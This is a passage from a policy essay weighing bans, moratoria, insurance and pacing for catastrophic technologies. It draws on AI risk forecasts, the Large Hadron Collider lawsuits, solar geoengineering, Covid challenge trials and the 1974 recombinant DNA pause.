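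Testing has a statistical limit, though. To be 95 per cent confident that a product fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million uses without a failure, because a product that failed once in a million uses would have a 5 per cent chance of surviving that many. Nobody can run such tests if one failure would end civilization. The developer must then rely on theory, as physicists did before the first atomic explosion, or on tests of weaker versions that may not behave like the full version. A test can also cause an accident if the system can escape from the laboratory.

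Liability backed by compulsory insurance leaves more of the details of safety to private companies. Officials do not have to know which precautions are best, because an insurer that will pay for an accident has a reason to find out. The insurer can charge more for a risky design or refuse to cover it, and a developer who is refused cover cannot legally operate until the design changes. Victims also receive compensation. Under a ban, nobody has a reason to find out how to make the technology safer.

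But insurers set prices mainly from past claims, and a technology that has never caused a catastrophe has no claims from one. Insurance also cannot pay for an extinction, so it would help prevent one only by making developers more careful about smaller accidents with the same causes.

### Temporary halts and protective technology

A conditional moratorium stops research while people find out whether it is safe. In 2014 the U.S. government suspended funding for certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in 2017, after introducing a new system for reviewing such proposals. A conditional moratorium gives researchers a reason to design better safeguards, which a permanent ban would not.

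The American suspension applied only to government funding, so it did not bind privately funded laboratories or those in other countries. Of all the alternatives to a ban, a moratorium comes closest to handling an irreversible accident, because it prevents the accident as a ban would for as long as it lasts. The danger returns when the moratorium ends, particularly if nobody can prove the technology safe without building it, as Ball suspects is the case with superintelligence.

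Bostrom's policy of differential technology development is to get protective technologies ready before dangerous ones. It does not have to stop any technology from being developed. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-distance sailing. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Sandberg divides the protective technologies into three kinds by how they work. Some make the dangerous technology safer, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others reduce the harm it does. For example, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses would protect people if one of those viruses escaped from a laboratory. The third kind replaces the dangerous technology, as solar panels can replace coal-fired power stations. The price of solar panels has fallen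 by about 20 per cent each time the total number sold has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price by almost 90 per cent, so governments that paid for early panels made all the later ones cheaper.

This policy also needs less agreement than a ban, which a single defector can defeat. If five foundations each independently had a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful vaccine project, the chance that all five would reject it is about 1 per cent, and one grant may be enough to start the work. Cryptographers are already taking this approach to quantum computers, which could break most of today's encryption once they are powerful enough. Sandberg reports that Google and the U.S. National Security Agency are among those racing to deploy resistant codes first.

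But it is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it in the 1960s. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from a defining feature, as with research meant to make a virus more transmissible, and hardest to predict for general-purpose technologies.

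A protective technology also has to be in use, not just invented, before the first accident if that accident would be irreversible. The locks on nuclear weapons took years to install, and American officers resented them and may even have set the codes to all zeros.

### Pacing AI in 2026

AI has become the main test of whether regulation can replace a ban. Sandberg expects disaster if very powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Because he considers AI so desirable, he thinks developing safety techniques is the most plausible way to avoid that disaster. Several proposals in 2026 were meant to slow AI development to allow more time for this work. Employees called for pacing in a July letter, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

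Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

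The companies' pledges thus cover the part of the plan that burdens them least. Company evaluators may discover a dangerous capability early, but this slows development only if somebody acts on their findings. Coordinating the speed of progress would slow the industry, but no company can coordinate alone. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's help.

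So far the U.S. government has offered something milder. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force," as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

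Like More's list of alternatives, the accord emphasizes self-regulation and outside scrutiny. It is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own controls, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop. The accord is therefore a poor test of what regulation could achieve, since licensing and compulsory insurance depend on penalties, which it lacks.

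Miotti objects to pacing because slower development still ends in superintelligence. How much that matters depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction, and that researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a safe method. If superintelligence arrives in two years, they have a 19 per cent chance of finding the method in time. If pacing stretches the two years to ten, their chance rises to 65 per cent. That is a large improvement, but it leaves a 35 per cent chance of extinction, so prohibitionists want building superintelligence to be illegal until a safe method exists.

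Supporters of pacing can answer that researchers learn about safety partly by studying more capable systems, so a complete halt might reduce the 10 per cent. Sandberg also describes the argument that development should be cautious but quick because a safe superintelligence might protect humanity from engineered diseases and other dangers that persist while people wait. He notes that researchers dispute this argument and that superintelligence might bring new risks. The argument is persuasive only if those other dangers are large compared with the danger of building superintelligence too soon.

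Limiting the pace of AI development would require much of the same enforcement as a ban. An authority would have to know how much computing power each company was using and be able to shut down any that exceeded the agreed pace. A government that doubts anyone could enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence has similar reasons to doubt a worldwide limit on pace, although companies may resist a limit less because it lets them keep working.

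## How probable must a catastrophe be to justify a ban?

Before a government enforces a ban on a technology, or even a limit on how fast it is developed, it needs some idea of how large a danger would justify doing so. A simple way to begin is to compare the lives the technology would save with the lives it might end.

### The break-even sum

Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year for fifty years, or 50 million in all, but might also cause human extinction. If it has a probability *p* of killing the 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is *p* × 8 billion. This equals the number of lives saved when *p* is 50 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.6 per cent. A ban that worked perfectly would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if the risk were higher than that.

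The probability of catastrophe needed to justify a ban rises with the technology's benefits, so a technology that saved ten million lives a year would be worth a risk of about 6 per cent. This threshold also rises if the ban is less effective at reducing the risk. If a ban stopped all of the benefits but only half of the risk, the threshold would double from 0.625 to 1.25 per cent.

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether each prevented birth is a loss comparable to a death. If it is, and another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, the threshold for a ban falls to about 0.05 per cent. With 10 trillion future people, it falls to 0.0005 per cent, or one in 200,000.

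These low figures assume that the benefits stop after fifty years. About 130 million people are born each year. If the technology kept saving a million lives a year for as long as humanity lasted, the benefits would grow along with the potential loss, and the threshold would settle near 1 in 130 (0.8 per cent) however long the future was. Benefits are unlikely to last forever, because people would probably find another way to save those lives, but an estimate that includes distant losses must also include distant benefits.

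The calculation changes again if a ban only delays the technology. A ban that collapses after ten years results in 10 million deaths. To offset these deaths, it would have to lower the eventual chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points, for example from 2 per cent to 1.875 per cent. That is a small reduction to expect from ten years of safety research, provided the ban doesn't stop the research as well.

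A ten-year delay is worth something even if the risk of extinction stays at 2 per cent, because everybody gets ten years that they might have lost. If the technology would have saved 10 million people in that time, and each would have lived another 40 years, the delay loses 400 million years of life. It gains 2 per cent of the 80 billion years that 8 billion people live in a decade, or 1.6 billion. This reasoning appeals mainly to people who count only those now alive. If future generations matter most, extinction in ten years is almost as bad as extinction today, so delay helps only if it lowers the risk.

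### What forecasters expect

For AI and engineered germs, the available figures for *p* are people's judgments. The most systematic set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Clancy writes that the organizers recruited 170 people, half of them superforecasters, who had done well at predicting short-term events, and half specialists in the dangers. They made forecasts, argued about them in groups, and revised them.

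The table gives their median answers for the period to 2100. The extinction figures are from the tournament's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, and the others are from Clancy.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
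| A pathogen that nobody engineered does the same | 3.62% | 8.14% |

For both AI and engineered pathogens, the 0.6 per cent threshold falls between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction. A government would therefore allow the imaginary technology if it trusted the superforecasters and ban it if it trusted the specialists. Debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The sample was small, with only 14 specialists in biosecurity.

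Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. Both groups may also have underestimated the danger, but faster progress alone doesn't establish that.

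Other estimates for AI are higher. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. With Hinton's 10–20 per cent included, the highest estimate for AI is about 50 times the lowest, and the highest for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from definitions, since some of these estimates include disasters that people would survive. But rewording the survey question doubled the median answer, so the respondents probably had no firm number in mind.

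### A year of science, weighed against engineered viruses

Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to work out whether faster science is worth the danger. He assumes that at some point biology will let small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature, and he calls what follows the "time of perils." In the simplest version of his model, a parent can pause science for one year, which delays the time of perils by a year but also delays science's benefits. The parent cares equally about a child and a grandchild. The main inputs are:

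- **Income.** A year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 per cent. Clancy assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and calculates that this adds about 0.125 per cent to a person's lifetime welfare.
- **Health.** Average life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of the rise, which adds another 0.26 per cent to lifetime welfare.
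- **Danger.** Without the pause, the child spends one more year in the time of perils, with an extra chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born.

Science takes so long to affect daily life that only the grandchild benefits, by about 0.39 per cent of a lifetime's welfare. Two lives depend on the child's survival, so an annual danger of *d* causes an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes' welfare. This loss equals the benefit when *d* is about 0.2 per cent. If the danger is greater, the parent should pause science.

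In the fuller model that Clancy prefers, science does more harm than good if the risk exceeds 0.12 per cent a year. He calculates that the tournament's forecasts imply a risk of 0.002 per cent a year if the superforecasters are right and 0.04 per cent if the specialists are. Even the higher figure is only a third of the break-even level, so in this model science is well worth the risk.

This result leaves out the chance that a virus ends civilization, which the specialists put at about 140 times the superforecasters' estimate. In one version of the model, if the specialists are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is vastly higher if the superforecasters are right, and Clancy leans towards their estimate.

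The model leaves out risks from AI, and its threshold is too high for judging a ban on a single line of research. Suppose a branch of virology supplied a hundredth of the benefits of science but half of the danger. Its break-even risk would be 0.0012 per cent a year, a hundredth of Clancy's figure. The superforecasters' estimate would put its actual risk at 0.001 per cent, just too low to justify a ban, while the specialists' would put it at 0.02 per cent, which would clearly favour one. The same forecasts that count strongly against a general halt to science can therefore support a narrow ban, if people can identify a branch that is so dangerous and contributes so little.

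### The ruin argument

Some people reject this kind of weighing when the loss would be total. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare humanity to a gambler who cannot keep playing after losing everything. If a technology carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1 per cent.

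Even a small risk of catastrophe becomes likely to end in one if it is taken often enough. Someone who thinks a one-in-ten-thousand gamble is reasonable has the same reason to accept it again, and the chance of surviving 10,000 such gambles is about 37 per cent. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable, and they would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk.

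Nassim Taleb and his colleagues limit their precautionary principle to irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Crossing a road falls outside it because one pedestrian's mistake doesn't cause everyone else to make the same one. They would apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear power while its use is small enough that accidents remain local, and they also exempt vaccines. But they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and cover huge areas with the same genes. Decades of safe harvests would not reassure them, because a long run without disaster doesn't show that the next harvest will be safe.

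The arithmetic of repeated exposure is correct, but it assumes that the risk does not fall over time. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent in the first year and then fell by a tenth every year, the chance of surviving forever would be about 90 per cent. The tournament's specialists expected a similar decline in the risk of engineered pandemics that kill over 1 per cent of humanity. Clancy calculates that their forecasts imply an annual risk of 0.35 per cent between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 per cent afterwards.

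Some risks are also taken only once. If the first superintelligence would either kill everyone or prove permanently safe, and the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent, the total risk would stay at 1 per cent. The ruin argument applies better to an industry that keeps releasing more powerful systems and takes a new risk with each.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This is the weaker part of their case. Experts put the annual chance of a large asteroid striking the Earth at around one in a billion. If extinction were infinitely bad, governments should spend everything they have on preventing even so unlikely a strike. A ban might also slightly increase the chance of extinction, for example by blocking a defence against disease, and then the expected harm would be infinite with or without the ban.

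They avoid some of these results by treating certain risks as practically zero. They argue that scratching one's nose will not end life on Earth, since nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. That is sensible, but it reintroduces probability to decide which risks count. It also leaves their case on crops incomplete, because a gene's ability to spread everywhere makes worldwide harm possible but doesn't establish that the harm would amount to ruin.

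### Pascal and the opposite catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson objected in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002) that if the bare possibility of catastrophe is reason enough to forbid a technology, it is also reason enough to forbid the ban, since the ban might cause a catastrophe too. For instance, nobody can prove that a ban won't lead to an economic depression, and the depression to a nuclear war. Manson's objection is similar to a standard reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything they would give up. The reply is that there might be a different god who punishes exactly that belief.

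Defenders of precaution answer that the threat must be realistic, the condition Gardiner attached to maximin. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why this helps in *Probing the Improbable*. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. They stop cancelling when people have more reason to expect disaster from one choice than the other. An engineered virus is a realistic threat in this sense, because viruses already spread and kill.

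However, a plausible mechanism is only a reason to do the break-even calculation. That calculation is still needed to tell whether the threat is large enough to justify a ban. Depressions have contributed to wars, so Manson could say that his chain of events is plausible too. To answer him, people have to estimate both dangers and compare them. Suppose the technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction and the ban has a 0.02 per cent chance. The dangers don't cancel, because the ban prevents a net 6.4 million expected deaths among people now alive. But that isn't enough to justify the ban if the technology would have saved 50 million lives.

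The objection has less force with AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a modern version called "Pascal's mugging," in which a large enough imagined disaster makes any probability seem to matter. It replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny." Even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about one in 260. The essay also answers the complaint that such numbers are subjective. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers warned against launching it, though they had no large statistical trials to support them. Managers still had to decide with only the engineers' judgment to go on. That is a good reason to take expert judgment seriously, though a high estimate may still be wrong.

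### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An extremely low number may be wrong too. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

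The total risk is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument behind it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first part is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

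One in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island. The argument took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

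That argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. Anyone alive to consider the question must be on a planet that survived, so they would see the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the accelerator started running. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

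The second one-in-a-thousand figure is harder to defend, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as that one apparently did. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the total chance would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper, and calculate that even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

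Several independent safety arguments are more reliable than one, because all of them would have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. They argued that any black hole would evaporate. If it didn't, it should carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made similar black holes long ago, and their charge would have stopped them inside the Earth, which has survived. If the black hole were stable, uncharged and able to consume the Earth quickly, others like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

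All these risks are far below the 0.6 per cent threshold. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion, which is easily outweighed by a technology that saves 50 million lives. If an experiment saves no lives, only its scientific value can justify the same risk.

### The collider in court

In March 2008, shortly before the Large Hadron Collider was due to start, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the U.S. government and CERN, the collider's European builder, in federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They feared that its collisions might create a black hole, or exotic particles that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. According to the court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they relied on a U.S. law that requires an environmental study before any major federal action, and on European policy documents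 about precaution.

The court rejected the claims based on the European documents because those documents were not part of American law. In September 2008 it dismissed the rest of the case against the U.S. government. The judge found that the government's contribution of $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, did not give her jurisdiction under the environmental law. But she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists."

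Wagner appealed and lost. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because the law requires "some credible threat of harm" and he had offered only a speculative fear. The judges added that a ruling in his favour would have achieved nothing, since CERN was not a party and the U.S. government did not control the collider.

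Opponents in Europe also failed. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because CERN has immunity there by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. In Germany, a woman went to the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent the collider from running at full power. The court declined to hear her case in February 2010. It held that a complainant must explain how the experiment could conceivably cause the feared disaster, however large that disaster would be. Otherwise anyone could stop any research by predicting something terrible enough, which is close to Manson's objection.

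None of these courts decided which physicists were right, and Johnson explains why that would have been so hard. Few people understand the physics, and nearly all of them have a stake in the outcome, because they fear for either their careers or their lives. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help if the loss is infinite, because any risk above zero, even one in a trillion, then makes the expected loss infinite. The case would depend on whether the risk was exactly zero or just very small, and no judge could tell the difference. The collider has been smashing particles together since November 2009 without disaster, but that doesn't settle the question, because in some of the feared scenarios a black hole would grow unnoticed for years.

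Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine how reliable a risk assessment is, rather than estimate the probability themselves. They would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, and whether they had been credulous or negligent or had reasons to favour one answer. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, develops this into a test that regulators and international bodies could also use. The test would not require anyone to choose between competing scientific theories, and an unfavourable finding would not automatically lead to a ban.

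Judges are better equipped for this task, since they assess the motives and care of witnesses every day. A judge can notice, without understanding black holes, that CERN's own safety group wrote the report declaring its collider safe. But judges would still miss subtle errors. Expert physicists overlooked the flaw in the Long Island assessment for years, and a judge would probably not have found it sooner. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the more modest point that a very small probability estimate should not end the inquiry. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly greater.

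An unreliable assessment doesn't show how large the danger is, however. The experiment may be safe even if the people who checked it were careless or biased. A court or regulator could reasonably halt the work until independent scientists have produced a better assessment, which is a case for a moratorium. To justify a permanent ban, somebody would still have to show that the danger outweighs what the technology offers.

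## Have tempting technologies ever been left unbuilt?

If somebody will build a dangerous technology whatever the law says, even a well-founded estimate of the danger gives no reason to ban it. The prediction that somebody will build it is partly a claim about history, so past restraint can test it. The most direct tests are cases without a worldwide treaty ban, where people held back by choice, because their profession disapproved, or because national law stopped them.

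### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of concerns about harm to others. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, wants to know when such concerns can overcome a large incentive. The project excludes companies that drop a product because it would lose money, but includes people who hold back because of a danger that others fear and they themselves do not believe in.

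This rule is stricter than the argument about extinction requires. A machine that kills everybody also kills its builder, so a builder who believes in the danger has a selfish reason to stop. The rule also covers the harder case of a builder who doesn't believe in the danger.

The project has investigated three cases. The figures come from its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Since | Main obstacle |
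|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | 1974 | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

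Nuclear power is weak evidence against the inevitability thesis, because some countries refused it while others built it. But it shows how a refusal can sustain itself. Rick Korzekwa explains in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Builders therefore lost the chance to learn how to make them cheaply and safely, and high costs became another reason not to build.

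Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have the most influence early on. His main doubt is how strongly anyone was tempted, because a technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world without anybody being able to collect the money. He isn't sure whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

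The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has cast a wider net. In an undated online comment, Maas described a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis. His essay for Verfassungsblog, *Paths Untaken* (2022), separates technologies that arrived late from those that people considered and gave up. He attributes the delays to six causes:

- **Nobody saw the opportunity.** People had been weaving for 5,000 years when the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
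- **Investors were unsure of the law.** For centuries the English neglected mechanized sawmills because many of them wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
- **Local taste favoured something else.** American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones.
- **A government decided against it.** Japan's Tokugawa shoguns suppressed firearms for about 250 years.
- **Officials fought among themselves.** Such quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles.
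- **Earlier choices took the money and attention.** Computer hardware that suited other methods may have set back neural networks by decades.

People have abandoned technologies such as nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and an early Soviet version of the internet. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Many of these are poor examples of restraint. The flying shuttle went unbuilt only because nobody had thought of it. Electric cars lost ground partly because a battery stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. Maas also lists Project West Ford, an American scheme to reflect radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, but the U.S. Air Force did put the needles there in 1963. It dropped the idea largely because communications satellites worked better. The list is a useful source of possible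 evidence, but each case needs checking.

### Blocking sunlight

The best-known form of solar geoengineering, which Baum describes, would cool the planet with particles in the stratosphere. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and benefit the world by $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Large countries were the most likely to try geoengineering. Heninger estimates that one of them would gain a net benefit of around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less. The biggest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year, so they might just be able to afford geoengineering, but they would gain little and could face a backlash in important markets. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to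 geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate.

The first obstacle to solar geoengineering was a taboo among scientists, which kept papers on it to one or two a year until 2006. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Opponents then concentrated on outdoor experiments. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes a Harvard project that began in 2015 and planned to release a chalk-like powder from a balloon. Its researchers abandoned a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups organized against it, and they gave up the project in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying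 salt particles over the sea to brighten clouds.

Heninger thinks governments haven't tried to cool the planet because they won't do it without experiments that measure the risks, and opponents block those experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

There are two reasons to doubt that the temptation was ever as large as a value in the trillions would imply. First, particles could start to lower temperatures within months (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*), and most of the damage from warming lies ahead, so a government that waits has given up little so far. Korzekwa says this is why he is not surprised that nobody has done it yet, although it doesn't explain why there has been so little research. Second, the value is disputed. David Keith, a scientist who has long worked on the subject, says that research has found no "showstopper" risks and that the harms look small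 beside the benefits (*Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). But the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment finds that current evidence does not support the method as a viable response to climate change (Mathur, 2026, *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*). Climate models also cannot predict precisely how it would affect rainfall in particular regions.

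Whatever held people back is now weakening. The American start-up Make Sunsets has been launching balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022, most recently in February 2026, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. By 2025 it had released about a tenth of a tonne. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has a more serious plan. It estimates that a million tonnes of its particles a year would cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius for some $10 billion, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). That yearly amount is about ten million times what Make Sunsets had released by 2025.

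Stardust has raised $75 million. It says that governments should decide whether to use its technology, but SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* quotes experts who object that the company set its own rules and has no independent check on them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is also spending £57 million of public money on research, including a few small outdoor experiments. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland in November 2026.

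International law on geoengineering is patchy. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis, except for small studies. Roguski's *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (2026), an opponent's account of recent talks, reproduces the text and calls it a de facto moratorium. The decision carries no penalties, and the United States never joined the convention. Governments have proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents research finding that existing international law nonetheless points towards leaving the technology unused.

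Mexico announced in 2023 that it would ban the deployment of geoengineering. At least three American states (Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana) have banned it outright. Since 2023, lawmakers in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against geoengineering, weather modification or both, according to the University of Houston Law Center (2026). In case someone goes ahead anyway, the European Union has issued a €35 million tender for research on how to detect an intervention and trace its source.

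Still, as of October 2026 nobody had cooled the planet on purpose, 52 years after the date AI Impacts gives for the first proposal.

### Infecting volunteers

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. Steuwer (2024) explains in *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* that an ordinary trial usually needs far more volunteers and more time, because researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally.

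Vaccine companies could have run challenge trials early in the Covid-19 pandemic if regulators and ethics boards had agreed. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that this would have brought licensed vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost ten years of life, the trials would have saved about 72,000 to 576,000 people, which overlaps with AI Impacts' range. The top of the range is optimistic, because researchers would first have had to grow a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. British scientists did not infect their first volunteers until March 2021, when several countries were already vaccinating the public, and their study tested no vaccine.

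Ethics boards were the main barrier. The United States made them a legal requirement in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. A board is blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not if patients die because a vaccine came late. In 2020 doctors also had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became severely ill.

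The companies had no strong reason to challenge the boards. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the public, but Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that value.

The restraint was also partial. Researchers have used challenge trials to develop vaccines for malaria, typhoid, cholera and tuberculosis, according to NIHR Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *The power of Human Challenge studies in tackling infectious disease* (2024). Korzekwa counts at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018. The norm limits the method to diseases that doctors can treat or that seldom kill healthy adults. The norm held surprisingly well for Covid. Russia and China began giving people vaccines before large trials had finished, but neither is known to have sped up testing by infecting volunteers.

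### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other Californian scientists had found an easy way to splice genes into bacteria that many laboratories could use.

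In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but there are no known breaches.

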